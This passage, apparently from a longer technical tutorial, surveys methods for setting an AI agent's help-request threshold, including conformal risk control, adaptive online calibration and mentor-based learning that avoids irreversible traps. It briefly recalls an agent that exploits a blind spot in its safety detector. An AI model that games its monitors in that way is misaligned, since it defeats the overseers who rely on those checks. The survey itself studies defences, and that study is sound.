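Suppose the laboratory wants a miss rate of at most 20%, uses 2,000 labelled falls per round and sets τ to 0.5. It allows for up to 20 rounds with 95% confidence overall. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a confidence width of √(ln(800)/4,000), or 4.1 percentage points. The miss rates below are illustrative:

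| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in λ | 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.7 |
| Miss rate in the current recordings at the new λ | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Confidence width | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Allowance for the shift, τ × reduction | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Total | 20.0% | 20.0% |

After the first round, the arm asks at a trap score of 0.2 or more. The laboratory runs it with this threshold and records 2,000 new falls. These falls already reflect the first change, so the second allowance has to cover only the move from 0.8 to 0.7. The procedure ends when the next step would be too small, in this example 0.05 or less.

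Li and colleagues proved that, with the chosen confidence, every threshold used along the way keeps the risk within α. The final threshold is also not too cautious. In the example, its true miss rate would be at least 6.8%. If the sample is too small to give these guarantees, the agent stays at its starting point, where it always asks for help.

The guarantee depends on τ being large enough, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem. In the earlier rack example, human help raised the miss rate from 7.3% to 20.3% by changing which falls the arm met. If that increase came from a change of 0.2 in λ, the sensitivity would be at least 0.65, and a laboratory that had guessed 0.5 would have no guarantee. A very high τ is safer, but it makes each step smaller and the process longer.

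The researchers tested the method on credit data, simulating applicants who made themselves look less risky in response to the lender's threshold. Because they had written the simulated response, they could check that its sensitivity was at most 1.38. The risk stayed within its limit of 0.3 when τ was at or above the true sensitivity, and also for some lower values of τ, including 0.5. However, the limit was loose. Half of the applicants had serious payment problems, and the loss was averaged over all applicants, so a limit of 0.3 would let the lender automatically approve 60% of those applicants with serious payment problems.

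A second version limits the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is more informative when most cases have no loss. It needed 10,000 cases per round in the credit test, and τ had to be ten times the sensitivity because the entire shift can fall on the worst tenth of cases.

The labels are also harder to get for an arm than for a credit simulation, because when a human helps, the laboratory can't observe whether the mug would have fallen. It needs a reliable way to judge this, such as a simulator that replays each attempt without help.

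### Safety margins that allow for policy changes

Engineers can instead calculate how far other people or objects might move in response to a new policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues did this for their self-driving car. The car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a tube around it. After a batch of drives, it calculates q, a radius that would have contained nearly all the real paths under its current policy. It then plans the next policy with a radius of at least

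q + b × (largest change in the car's commands),

where b is the furthest that the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in those commands.

The next commands themselves depend on the radius, so the researchers also assume a limit on how much they change when the radius does. Multiplying the two limits gives κ, the furthest the pedestrian's path can move for each metre of change in the radius. If κ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies the resulting condition is

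(q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q is at most r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q is greater than r,

where r is the current radius. If r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 metres. The car cannot go straight to 1 metre because its bolder driving might make pedestrians less predictable. If q instead comes out at 2.2 metres, the next radius is 2.4 metres with κ at 0.5, but 4 metres with κ at 0.9. As κ approaches 1, the required radius grows without limit, because each widening could provoke almost as much extra movement as it allows for.

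The method guarantees that each new policy will be safe with probability 1 − α, at a chosen confidence level over the random draw of calibration data. That confidence level applies to each update separately. At 95%, and with independent errors, there is a 64% chance that the guarantee fails for at least one of 20 updates. Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing the permitted error among all the rounds in advance.

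Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the pedestrian moved away from the car but the car's prediction was a straight path. They used 1,000 drives per round, a 10% limit on failures and 95% confidence. To allow for an unlucky sample, the calculation uses a stricter 6.1% limit, and with fewer than 150 drives no radius would qualify. The radius and the objective value of the car's route settled after a few rounds, and the safety rate stayed at the required level. But each drive was planned over only five steps of a tenth of a second, and the condition that κ be below 1 sometimes failed. The researchers therefore estimated κ and tuned it to improve performance, so the result supports the update rule but does not confirm the theorem.

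*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, applies the same idea to controllers that continuously correct a machine's commands to keep it safe and moving towards its goal. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead recalibrates until the policy and the behaviour around it stop changing each other, and aims for safety at that point. This may suit a simulator, but on a real arm, any earlier update could lead to a trap the arm cannot recover from.

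*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots. Each mission gets one score per type of robot, because robots on the same mission affect one another and do not count as separate cases. If no new margins satisfy the conditions, the team returns to its original wide margins, which are assumed to be safe.

In simulations of ground robots and drones moving in formation around obstacles, the full method stayed above its 90% target. A version that recalibrated after every 300 missions but made no allowance for the shift fell below the target after the first update, and more of its robots collided with obstacles. Keeping the margins from the first calibration did substantially worse, so recalibrating and allowing for the next change both mattered. The full method can also be more cautious than necessary.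 When six drones shared a load, 99.9% of missions met the requirement for one type of drone and 96.1% for the other, against the same 90% target.

A laboratory could use a similar allowance for its help-request threshold. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.30, and an update can lower the score of any trap by at most 0.05, a threshold of 0.25 keeps the guarantee. But this works only if the traps are otherwise the same and small changes in movement have small effects. At the edge of a table, a difference of one millimetre can decide whether a mug falls. The constant in the theory must cover this jump, and it could be so large that the arm would always have to ask for help.

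### A safe start and a limit on each change

Each method depends on a safe starting point and a limit on how far the next policy or threshold can move from it:

| Method | Starting point | What limits the change | What the designer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Recordings from a policy already in use | The largest weight that the data can support | Accurate weights and the same outcomes in the same situations |
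| Conformal Policy Control | A policy with risk within α | The cap β | The policies' probabilities and a stable environment |
| Performative Risk Control | Always asking for help | τ × the reduction in caution | An upper limit on the effect of changing the threshold |
| Margins for policy changes | A margin wide enough for the first policy | The extra margin for each change | An upper limit on how strongly others react |

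The result Mahrous and Di Pietro proved for strong feedback applies to any method with limited data, so these four methods are not the only ones that need a limit on change.

Starting with a policy of always asking may still be unsafe. Li and colleagues assume zero loss at their most cautious setting, but if people save only 95% of falling mugs, 5% of falls go unprevented from the start. Fatigue could raise that rate, so the laboratory would have to measure the combined miss rate at the starting setting before relying on it.

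Collecting the data can also be impractical. Recording 2,000 falls per round would take about 40,000 unassisted attempts if one in 20 ended in a fall. Conformal Policy Control can reuse the safe policy's recordings for several new policies, which helps considerably when traps are hard to record.

It also protects most directly against an agent that finds a blind spot in its detector, as the Road Runner agent did. If the safe policy does something in one episode in a million, and the compromise can make any episode at most ten times as likely, the agent will do it in at most one episode in 100,000, however much reward that earns. But the same cap would also limit a new and safer way of carrying the mug if the old policy had almost never tried it.

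## Adjusting the threshold online from observed misses

Methods that act before deployment need a limit on how far the next shift can go. An agent can instead start with its current threshold and adjust it as it counts its misses. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a rule for doing this that needs no assumption about the data.

Let c be the arm's level of caution, so that it asks for help whenever its trap score is at least 1 − c. At c = 1 it always asks. After each step, the rule sets

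new c = old c + γ × (miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the arm has just missed a trap and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and γ is the *gain*, which sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 1% and γ at 0.05, a miss raises caution by 0.0495 and a clean step lowers it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels 99 clean steps. (Gibbs and Candès adjust the error rate that goes into the conformal calculation, not the cut-off itself, but the arithmetic is the same.)

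### Adding up the updates

The guarantee comes from summing the updates over T steps:

final c − starting c = γ × (number of misses − αT).

If requests always work, an arm with c at 1 or more has no misses, so its next update lowers c. Caution can therefore never exceed 1 + γ, and rearranging gives

number of misses ≤ αT + (1 + γ − starting c)/γ.

Dividing by T shows that the average error exceeds α by at most a constant over γT. This bound does not depend on how the data were generated, so it does not require exchangeability. It holds even if the policy changes every day or an adversary chooses the states.

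Gibbs and Candès studied predicted ranges, where the boldest setting always produces an error. The same sum therefore also limits the average error from below, so the average must approach α. Only the upper limit holds for the arm, because an arm that never asks for help has no misses when there are no traps.

One test applied the adaptive rule to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a gain of 0.005 and prediction ranges meant to be wrong 10% of the time. A fixed error level clearly failed on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule's error rate on these four, measured over 500-day windows, varied no more than the share of heads from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

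A larger gain adjusts the threshold faster but makes the agent swing between asking constantly and hardly asking. With a very small gain, the threshold behaves like a fixed one. In a simplified model that Gibbs and Candès analyse, the excess error shrinks each step by a fraction roughly equal to the gain, so with a gain of 0.005 it halves in about 140 steps.

The bound limits misses per step, not the miss rate, which is the share of traps the arm misses. If the arm meets a trap only once in 200 steps, it can satisfy a 1% cap on misses per step without ever asking for help. To control the miss rate, the laboratory has to update c only on steps with a trap, so it has to find out which steps had one.

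### Why the guarantee fails for final traps

Over 10,000 steps with α at 1%, the bound allows 100 misses plus the constant. If caution starts at 0.5, the constant is 11 with a gain of 0.05 and 101 with a gain of 0.005. Starting at full caution reduces it to 1. The bound allows the other 100 misses regardless of the gain or starting caution, and the rule tends to produce about that many because caution keeps falling as long as there are no misses.

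That may be tolerable for mugs that land on a carpet. With the irreplaceable vial, the first miss ends the run, so no correction can follow. Every step before that miss is clean, so every update lowers caution by the same amount. Caution therefore falls on a fixed schedule, from 1 to 0 in 2,000 steps, whatever the scores are.

Losing the vial would not violate the guarantee. If it fell at step 50, the error rate so far would be 2%, and the bound at that step (with caution starting at 0.5 and a gain of 0.05) allows 23%. With a smaller α, the number of allowed misses grows more slowly, but the constant in the bound is still at least 1, so the bound never rules out a first miss.

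### Near misses and proxy losses

The rule can still help with a final trap if the errors it counts are ones the agent survives. The laboratory could record an error whenever the vial comes within two centimetres of the edge without a request. With α at 1%, there would be roughly 100 near misses in 10,000 steps. If one near miss in 1,000 turned into a fall, the expected number of falls would be 0.1. But the guarantee doesn't cover this assumed rate, and a policy update could change it. The count would also exclude any vial that tips over without first coming near the edge.

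Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a signal that arrives at almost every step. A learned function scores the safety of each state, and a score below zero means failure is probably unavoidable. The system predicts the score that will follow an action, then computes it again from the next camera image. If the new score is lower than predicted by more than the current margin, the system counts an error and becomes more cautious. When the predicted score minus the margin is too low, a backup policy takes over, though a laboratory could call a human instead.

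In a simulated car under the same conditions as in training, a fixed threshold led to an average of 1.2 unsafe steps per run of about 600 steps. The adaptive rule led to none in 16 runs, but it used the backup policy for 22 steps per run instead of 10. With random disturbances to speed and steering, the adaptive rule averaged 2.4 unsafe steps and the fixed threshold 3.4. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the adaptive rule reduced unsafe steps from 140 to between 20 and 54, depending on α, while using the backup policy about as often as the fixed threshold did.

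"Unsafe" here means that the learned score was too low, not that the car crashed. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and describe early violations as the feedback that makes the system more cautious. The learned function can also miss some dangers. If it gives high scores right up to a crash, the predictions agree with the later scores and the system counts no error before the crash.

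### Conformal Decision Theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to a decision rule. The setting they adjust can be a threshold, a speed or the weight a robot gives to keeping its distance from people, and the loss can be any number from 0 to 1. If a higher setting means bolder behaviour, the update is

new setting = old setting + η × (ε − loss),

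where η is the gain and ε the target loss.

The guarantee requires that some setting is cautious enough. If the agent stays at or below that setting for K steps, its average loss over those steps must be no more than ε, whatever happens around it. K allows for delays, since a moving robot may need several steps to brake. The average loss over t steps is then at most

ε + ((starting setting − safe setting)/η + K)/t.

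The most cautious setting is to ask for help every time, but even that won't keep falls within the limit ε if the supervisor fails to prevent enough of them. Each unprevented fall also makes the arm ask more often, which can tire the supervisor and lead to more falls and still more requests.

In one of their simulations, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and a faster belt brings more items but also more failed grasps. The controller adjusted the belt's speed to keep failures at 5%, without a model of how speed affected them. Over 1,000 runs, it did as well as a controller set to the right speed from the start. The method suits this task well because a failed grasp loses only one item, so failures while the controller is learning do little harm.

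Their pedestrian test shows that a robot can meet a target for average distance and still hit someone. A simulated robot crossed a busy campus scene, built from recorded pedestrian movements, and had to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the lowest gain they tried, the robot collided with somebody even though its average distance was 3.3 metres. A planner that ignored people also collided, with an average distance of 4.1 metres. At the three higher gains, the robot avoided collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that used adaptive conformal inference to draw safety regions around people took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every gain. These figures all come from one scene with one start and one goal.

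In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) calculate a collision-avoidance constraint from the predicted paths of nearby people and again from their real paths, and base the loss on the gap between the two. The loss does not depend on distance or collisions, so every wrong prediction provides feedback, even if it puts nobody in danger.

### When the human answers only some requests

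All these updates assume that the agent learns of each error. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for robots that learn by imitating a human expert. Its system, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot plans. The interval should contain the action the expert would have chosen, and an error occurs when it doesn't. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes wider than a threshold.

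The robot can detect an error only when the expert acts. If the probability of this at a given step is p, the update is

new width = old width + (γ/p) × (error − α)

when the expert acts, and the width otherwise stays the same. If the expert acts at one step in five, each observation counts five times, which makes up on average for the four unseen steps.

With a constant gain γ, Zhao and colleagues bound the gap between the average error and α by B/(γT) + 1/(pT), where B is the largest possible error score, T is the number of steps, and p is the probability of feedback at each step. For an episode of 100 steps with B/γ = 10, the bound allows a gap of up to 15 percentage points if feedback comes at one step in five, and 60 if it comes at one step in 50. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots run for a limited time, and their method resets the intervals at the start of every episode, so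 T stays small. The bound can also hold only on average over the possible timings of the expert's actions, because in some episodes the expert never acts and the intervals never change.

In simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal in the fifth episode. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert input immediately rose from about 20% to about 60%. The simulated expert gave nearly all of the original 20% at random. With EnsembleDAgger, which relies on a safety classifier and on disagreement between several copies of the policy, the share rose only to about 30%. ConformalDAgger's error rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. The two methods performed about equally well when the expert did not change, or when only the robot's starting position did.

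In a test with a real robot arm wiping a whiteboard, the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested more help after the switch, and after retraining it produced a clearer zigzag than the other methods.

The guarantee covers the intervals but not the threshold at which the robot asks. The researchers set each method's threshold so that the robot asked few questions in the first episodes. They used 0.06 in the simulation. At 0.03 the robot also noticed when its teacher wanted something different, but it asked at 70% to 80% of steps even in the first episode, before anything had changed. The experiments measured how quickly the robot noticed this change, and they contained no traps.

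### Random requests and paid readings

Recalibrating only on traps that the arm asked about can push the threshold steadily upwards. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with random requests. The agent always asks when its score reaches the threshold, and asks with a small probability, such as 10%, when the score is below it. If a random request was useful, the threshold drops sharply, because that case represents about ten similar ones. If a request above the threshold was useful, the threshold rises slightly. With a target miss rate of 5% and a gain of 0.01, the drop is 0.085 and the rise is 0.0005.

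They tested this with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and mathematics. For each model and task, they set the target to the model's miss rate when it decided for itself whether to ask for help. The method's miss rate converged to these targets. A version that learned its score from feedback needed fewer requests than the model's own judgement in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using the model's stated confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes led to many more requests.

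The method requires knowing whether each help request was useful. A language model can write one answer without help and another with it, and Kiyani and colleagues compare the two. This comparison isn't possible for a robot arm, because after a rescue we can't observe what would have happened without it.

A request for information avoids this difficulty. Talli, Popovski and Simeone (2026), in *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing*, consider an agent in a data centre that steers a distant robot and tries to limit how often it requests a true reading of the robot's state. Between readings it works from an estimate. It requests a reading when the estimated chance that its planned action is much worse than the best one reaches a threshold. It also requests occasional readings at random. The reading arrives before the agent acts, so the agent can check whether its plan would have been a bad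 one and then choose the best action, assuming it can calculate how good each action is in a known state. An arm could similarly take a close-up picture of the mug before deciding whether to call anyone.

In simulations of 100,000 steps, the agent kept to its target of missing at most 30% of the bad plans, whether its estimates were accurate, overconfident or underconfident. Overconfident estimates led it to take more readings. A comparison policy trained from scratch, with a similar number of readings, missed up to 40%.

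Talli and colleagues call the guarantee worst-case because it holds for any sequence of states, but it limits only the average miss rate. The limit also tightens slowly. With random readings 10% of the time, a gain of 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula allows the miss rate to exceed its target by about 40 percentage points after 1,000 bad plans and by about 10 after 10,000. An agent that met that many real traps would need most of them to be harmless.

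### Recovery after an abrupt change

A long-run average is a poor guide to the miss rate just after a policy update. In the earlier example of two kinds of fall, learning raised the miss rate from 4.4% to 30.8%. Suppose the laboratory updates caution after every fall, with a target of 5% and a gain of 0.01, and caution has to rise by 0.1 to bring the miss rate back down. At first, each fall raises caution by an average of 0.0026. At that rate, recovery would take 39 falls, and the arm would miss 12 of them. Recovery actually takes longer, because the increases shrink as the miss rate approaches its target.

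Late feedback, such as a trap that nobody notices until the next scheduled reset, slows recovery. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that if each error becomes known τ steps late, the rule splits into τ separate, interleaved sequences, each updated once every τ steps. The constant in the guarantee then grows in proportion to the delay.

*Recovery time* is the number of steps until the error rate returns to its target. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) measured it for predictions of a simulated system after a sudden increase in noise. Adaptive conformal prediction took an average of 547 of the 640 observed steps to recover stably, excluding runs that never recovered. The test was strict, since even a well-calibrated method can leave the permitted band by chance.

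Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, attribute slow recovery to old prediction errors that stay in the calibration set unchanged. Their method recalculates all of them whenever new data arrive. In two simulated series that changed abruptly, its error rate stayed close to the 10% target while standard methods adapted poorly. But the method relies on regression models that allow quick recalculation, so it would not transfer directly to a trap detector built on a large neural network.

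Another approach is to detect the shift and start again. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds up the excess errors and declares a shift once the total passes a limit. A large shift can be detected soon after it happens, but only after some errors have occurred.

The laboratory knows when it updates its own policy, so it does not need to detect those changes. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) studies changes whose date is known in advance. On that date, the laboratory can return the arm to full caution instead of waiting for misses. This reduces the constant in the first bound to 1 for each update, but it also causes a burst of requests. With α at 1% and a gain of 0.05, caution takes at least 1,000 clean steps to fall back to 0.5.

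## How many requests are needed when no trap may be entered

The online rules keep average misses near a target over a long run, but they still allow a first miss. Several theorists have sought an agent that almost never enters a trap and also needs human help less and less often. Their results rely on a *mentor*, an adviser who acts safely and answers the agent's queries, rather than on exchangeability. Some of the results allow an adversary to choose what the agent meets next.

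### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a machine has two unmarked buttons. One starts useful work that continues forever, and the other locks the machine permanently. An agent that presses the left button with probability q fails with probability q if the left button is the bad one, and with probability 1 − q if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no algorithm is safe in both cases. The agent can't learn from practice, because the first press permanently determines the outcome. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

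*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from a similar example and describes how most learning theory avoids the problem. Some results assume the environment has no traps. Others assume the agent starts afresh after each episode, or judge it only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Algorithms built for the last setting eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions.

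The agent can solve the two-button problem with one query if the mentor knows which button is which. A real task involves far more choices than the agent could ask about, so the agent has to work out which ones it can already make from the mentor's earlier answers.

### Kosoy's threshold on hypotheses

Kosoy's agent begins with a finite list of N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads to a trap, and takes a best action with a probability of more than some small number ρ. The agent then works as follows:

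1. Every m steps, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If every one gives the mentor some chance of taking this action in this state, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it *delegates*, which means that the mentor acts in its place.
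4. It updates the probabilities after each step and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.

Suppose the arm is about to hang a mug on a rack and has two hypotheses left. Under the first, the rack is firm and the mentor uses it one time in five. Under the second, the rack is loose and the mentor never uses it. The arm delegates. If the mentor hangs the mug on the rack, this rules out the second hypothesis, and the arm can use the rack from then on. If the mentor puts the mug elsewhere, the second hypothesis becomes a little more likely. With even odds at the start and η at 1%, the arm drops the first hypothesis after the mentor avoids the rack 21 times in a row. If the rack is firm, the chance of this is 0.9%.

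A hypothesis that predicts a trap makes the agent ask for help only while its probability is at least η, so η acts as a help-request threshold. A high η is dangerous because misleading observations can push the true hypothesis below it, and the agent may then enter a trap that no other hypothesis predicted. Kosoy shows that the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1).

A low η leads to more delegations. Finding out which of N equally likely hypotheses is true takes ln N units of information, and each delegation provides at least an amount proportional to ηρ. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most proportional to ln N/(ηρ). For ten hypotheses, fewer than ten possible actions and a ρ of 0.1, the constants in Kosoy's proof give these limits:

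| η | Chance of dropping the true hypothesis, at most | Average number of delegations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 9% | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 61,000 |

Both columns are averages over which of the ten hypotheses is true, and the last column leaves out runs in which the agent drops the true hypothesis.

### Why η falls with the fourth root of the horizon

To choose η, Kosoy uses a bound on *regret*, the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Regret here runs from 0 to 1, and γ is the discount factor, so roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. The average regret is at most a constant times

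ηN + c/m + √((1 − γ)m ln N/η) + (1 − γ)m ln N × (1/ρ + A)/η²,

where A is the number of actions and c measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. The first term covers runs in which the agent drops the true hypothesis. The second comes from switching policy every m steps, the third from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the fourth from delegating to a mentor who may choose a safe but mediocre action.

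Take a job in which about 100 million steps matter, so that 1 − γ is 10⁻⁸. Let m be 100, and to see only the effect of η, set N, c, ln N and the factor (1/ρ + A) to 1:

| η | True hypothesis dropped | Switching | Learning | Delegating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.04 |

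The middle row is best, and its η of 0.01 is the fourth root of 1 − γ, which is 10⁻⁸ here. The same holds for other horizons. If η is (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m is (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and making any one of them shrink faster would make another shrink more slowly. A job 10,000 times as long therefore needs an η one tenth as large. The limit on delegations rises tenfold, but the delegations are spread over 10,000 times as many steps.

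### When a mentor is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, did not use a list of hypotheses. Their agent meets T situations in turn and either acts or queries the mentor in each one. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances across the T steps. The agent never observes the chances. As T grows, the share of steps with a query should approach zero, and so should the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's.

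In general, no algorithm can achieve both. Suppose each situation is a random point on a line of length 1, and there are two possible actions. The line has 10,000 sections, and a separate coin toss determines the right action in each. The wrong action carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe at the middle of a section and less towards its ends. A query in one section gives no information about the right action in any other.

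Over a million steps, an agent that makes 1,000 queries leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and it chooses wrongly about half the time in those sections. That amounts to about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows the right action everywhere is completely safe.

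With more queries, the agent could explore all 10,000 sections, but the line could also have more sections. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any algorithm whose query rate goes to zero, there are environments like this in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as T grows. The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

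### Learnable mentors and local generalisation

Far fewer requests are needed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Another is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation matches some policy in the class. The proof assumes either that the Littlestone dimension is finite, or that the VC dimension is finite and situations are not too concentrated in any small region.

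Even a simple rule can have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the arm may release a mug only beyond some unknown distance from the edge. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes an adversary that always picks the midpoint of the range where such a boundary could still lie. Each new case could then go either way given what the learner has seen, so the learner must call the expert or guess every time, without end.

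In that example, all wrong guesses of the same kind are equally bad, however close the case is to the boundary. Plaut, Zhu and Russell rule this out with an assumption they call *local generalisation*. If two situations are a distance x apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lx, where L is a constant. Suppose this holds in the midpoint example, with L = 1 and a range of length 1. After 30 queries, every later case lies within a billionth of the last one the agent asked about. Copying that answer for the next million steps adds less than 0.1% to the total risk.

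The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the policy class. It occasionally queries the mentor at random and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer, which limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The second part has the agent ask for help unless the mentor chose the proposed action in a nearby earlier query, which limits the danger of each departure.

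Together they bring both the query rate and the safety gap to zero. If one number can describe a situation, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the formulas give a query rate of 10% and a safety gap of 1% for a million steps, and about 3% and 0.1% for a billion. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that if an agent can learn a policy class when there is no catastrophic risk, it can also learn that class when there is, as long as it can ask for help.

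### Irreversible environments with infinitely many states

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. An arm that had pushed a mug into a corner it couldn't be recovered from would count as doing well if the mentor could do no better from there. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues instead runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the difference counts against the agent at every later step. The agent also has to earn reward as well as avoid traps. There are no resets, and the number of states can be infinite, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

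At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If the distance to that state is above a threshold, the agent asks for help. Nearby queries where the mentor chose a different action don't count, so an agent that has only seen the mentor push a mug from almost the same place would still ask before lifting it. The agent also sometimes asks for help at random, to keep learning the mentor's policy.

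In this setting, local generalisation means that if the agent copies the mentor's action from a state at distance x, the total variation distance between the next-state distributions under this action and the mentor's own is at most Lx. The sum of these total variation distances bounds the probability that the agent ends up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Since a trap can lose at most the reward of all T steps, the total regret is at most about T times this sum.

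A smaller distance threshold makes each copied action safer but requires more queries to cover the space. If n numbers describe a state, halving the distance multiplies the queries needed for coverage by 2ⁿ. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by setting the threshold at T^(−1/(n + 1)), and the share of steps with a query then falls as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). For a space of width 1, again without constants and logarithms, this gives:

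| Numbers describing a state, n | Distance threshold for a million steps | Share of those steps with a query | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 12 | 0.35 | 59% | 10⁵² |

Describing the positions and velocities of a gripper and a mug takes twelve numbers. Even if the state had only two numbers, an arm that takes ten steps per second would need about 3,200 years to reach a query rate of 1%. An earlier result for environments where every error is recoverable has the same exponent, so traps are not the only reason the query rate falls so slowly.

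Kosoy's bounds avoid this exponential growth by assuming a finite number of states. Kosoy's agent can also do better than its mentor, since it only needs the mentor to take the best action occasionally. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models and assigns each a probability. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts. With β at 95%, it ignores only models that together have a probability below 5%. This method requires neither a distance measure nor a finite number of states.

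To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin, or if all its own plans have a worst-case value of zero. Raising β adds more world-models to the worst-case calculation, which can only lower the worst-case value, so with the same beliefs the agent is more likely to defer.

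This can protect the agent from traps that nobody has described to it. For an event that has never happened, such as the vial breaking, we can imagine a world identical to the real one except that all reward stops once the vial breaks. While the vial is intact, both worlds produce the same observations, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If β is high enough to include the imagined world, every plan that breaks the vial has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either chooses another plan or defers.

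Let w be the imagined world's initial probability. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own action. If w is 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999, and a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee. They suggest that an initial period in which only the mentor acts could help, because the agent would then start by assigning the true model a higher probability. They also proved that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

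### Thresholds for longer jobs and more experienced agents

A longer job calls for a more cautious threshold. Both η and the distance threshold shrink as the horizon grows, but slowly. Making the job 10,000 times longer divides η by ten and, in twelve dimensions, only about halves the distance threshold. The expected-cost rule also calls for more caution in longer jobs, because a trap entered early in a long job wastes more work.

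Experience should make requests rarer without loosening the threshold. In all these methods, η, the distance threshold or β stays fixed throughout the job. The agent asks less often because it has ruled out hypotheses or because more of the states it meets lie close to earlier queries. Under an adaptive online rule, every step without a miss loosens the threshold, even if the agent has learned nothing about the traps ahead. For a job of unknown length, Plaut and colleagues suggest a standard technique that assumes a short job and doubles the assumed length whenever the job runs over. Each doubling would make the distance threshold stricter.

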